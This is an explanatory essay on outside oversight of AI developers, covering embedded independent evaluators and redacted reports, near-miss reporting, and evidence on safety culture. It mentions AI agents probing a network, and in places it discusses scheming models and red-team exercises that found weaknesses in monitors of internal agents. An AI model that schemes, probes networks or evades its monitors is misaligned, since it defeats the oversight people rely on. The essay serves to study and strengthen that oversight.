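Reserved staff still work where outsiders can't see them. Independent evaluators inside the company can make hidden measures more visible, and in October 2026 Anthropic began trying this on a larger scale.

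Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can require them to remove non-public information. METR may then disclose that Anthropic did so and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

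The first big test of these terms was METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

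Inside access clearly helped, because only someone who had read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report could notice how they differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version expressed less certainty that the speed-up was below a factor of two, and called a higher factor plausible. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

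In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, the evaluators write that they could share their main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative from the public version. The chair of a committee in the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions, and on December 4 Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report. The letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

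Members of Parliament now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That's an improvement, because METR has no product to sell and has publicly contradicted the company. But an evaluator needs the company's cooperation to get access again, and that could make the evaluator more cautious.

Evaluators can also test hidden safeguards directly. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses. Such tests are better evidence than a company's own description of its monitor, but they cover only what the evaluators look at. The March exercise covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring, and the open internet connections in its partner's test environments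 went unnoticed until July.

More access also creates risks. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed METR's infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive, but an organization that holds several developers' secrets will be an attractive target.

Funding is another problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for similar work, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) says Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

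The review of Google DeepMind's safety case shows how much outsiders can do with almost no access. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, using only public documents apart from one clarification at the start and comments on a draft at the end. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that a model could only cause such harm if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have both abilities.

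The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had used this argument to decide on deployment or whether it was only research. The argument didn't define "severe harm", so they chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. They also didn't know which tools the model could use, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

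Even so, the reviewers found a substantial weakness in the argument. It assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under the same oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required concealment. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but the damage from the CrowdStrike update is well above it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

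Outsiders can find bad reasoning without inside access, but they need that access to check facts. They also need a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. By that argument, a company that invites evaluators before writing down its safety argument is adopting measures in the wrong order.

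### Reports of near misses

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are useful for setting priorities because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a company has one serious accident every five years and 50 near misses with the same causes in that time. It can learn from ten near misses a year instead of waiting for an accident. By checking which measure was most often missing, it can estimate a little better how much harm each measure would prevent.

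Aviation has the best-known system. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

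Two years later, the US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. The regulator can't use the report to punish the pilot, and it normally waives the penalty if it learns of the violation another way. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

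Reporting safety concerns to a neutral office makes speaking up less risky, because the office can't fire the person who wrote the report. An AI engineer who sees agents probing a network currently has to tell an employer that has a launch date to meet. An office that removes names and company secrets from reports would make speaking up easier, although removing the secrets from a report about an unreleased model may be much harder than removing a pilot's name from an aviation report.

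The system has collected more than two million reports and prompted many specific fixes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, radar and training have also improved, so the accident rate doesn't measure how much the reports contributed.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) describes a review of 795 patient records at three American hospitals that had reporting systems. The study's methods together found 393 cases of harm, of which staff had voluntarily reported four. A company that relies on reports alone could also miss most problems, so it needs to search its records too, as Anthropic eventually did.

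Managers can also easily misread the number of reports. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found more recorded errors in units with better leadership, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A company that rewards teams for having few near misses will probably get fewer reports without becoming safer.

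Reports also have to reach people who will act on them. OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, but AISI still went ahead with its own risky tests.

### Organizations that rarely fail

Some organizations seem to do many of these things out of habit. In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte of the University of California, Berkeley, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company with a nuclear plant. The researchers called these high-reliability organizations because they did dangerous work constantly but had very few serious accidents.

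*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers. Aircraft landed on a moving deck at short intervals, and most of the crew were very young and soon moved on. In busy periods, people deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if something looked dangerous, and wasn't punished for being wrong.

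Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew more general lessons in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The organizations they describe treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to the work as it happens. They also practice recovering from mistakes and let experts decide in an emergency. In one example, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The carrier sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the sailor received a formal commendation, a visible reward for prevention, which is otherwise hard to see.

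The Berkeley group picked organizations with good records and didn't compare them with similar organizations that had the same habits but bad records, so it's hard to know which habits mattered. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined America's nuclear forces, which also looked extremely reliable, and found a long series of close calls, some of which the organizations had explained away.

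The habits of aircraft carrier crews may not transfer to a company that releases a new model every few months. A carrier crew repeats much the same landing thousands of times and knows within seconds whether it went wrong. An AI developer's staff have less chance to learn what normal looks like, because the models keep changing and a failure can go unnoticed in a log for seven months. Unlike a carrier, a developer also has competitors that benefit when it pauses work, even briefly. Rapid staff turnover is not the obstacle, since the carriers had plenty of it too.

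The right to stop the work should transfer best, because it doesn't depend on long experience with one machine. The staff who got OpenAI's alert on June 27 might have acted differently if stopping a test had been routine and blameless.

### Whether culture programs reduce accidents

Kroll and colleagues argue that isolated practices can't make AI safe, because safety depends on how people, incentives and technology work together. On that view, a company can't create a safety culture just by copying these habits from a list. They also warn about "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits that nobody has shown to reduce harm, and about companies that are always in a rush.

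Practices may still be useful. Kroll and colleagues recommend some, including senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses and rewards for "curmudgeons" who keep finding fault with the plan. Their evidence comes from disasters, though, so it has the opposite selection problem to the Berkeley research. It leaves out the many rushed companies that never have a disaster and so don't get written about.

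Experiments would be more convincing, and hospitals have run a few. The most famous aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care units in Michigan. Staff learned about safety, teams worked on their own hazards, and doctors followed five simple steps for inserting and removing catheters. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reported that the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months.

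The Michigan study had no control group. When England tried a similar program, infections in adult intensive care units fell by about 60 percent, but Bion and colleagues (2013) found in *'Matching Michigan'* that they were also falling in units that hadn't yet started the program. Much of the improvement seems to have been part of a wider trend.

*A Multicenter, Phased, Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial to Reduce Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections* (Marsteller et al., 2012) tested the approach in 45 American intensive care units. The infection rate fell from 4.5 to 1.3 in units that started the program at once and from 2.7 to 2.2 in units that had to wait. The first group started with a higher rate, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal, but the difference in improvement is still large.

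That's fairly good evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show that culture was the part that worked, since washing hands and cleaning the skin prevent infections whatever people believe about safety. Dov Zohar came closer to testing culture alone in *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002). Supervisors of 36 work groups at a repair center got weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety. Minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs. But the study covered only one workplace, and minor injuries may have little in common with rare disasters.

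For AI companies, the safest lesson is probably to attach any culture program to a specific procedure, as the hospitals did. A developer could also test it the same way. It could pick 20 teams at random to start using the dependency check this quarter while 20 others wait, then plant one fault in each team's setup, such as a monitor that receives no logs. If 14 teams in the first group found their fault and only 6 in the second did, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.
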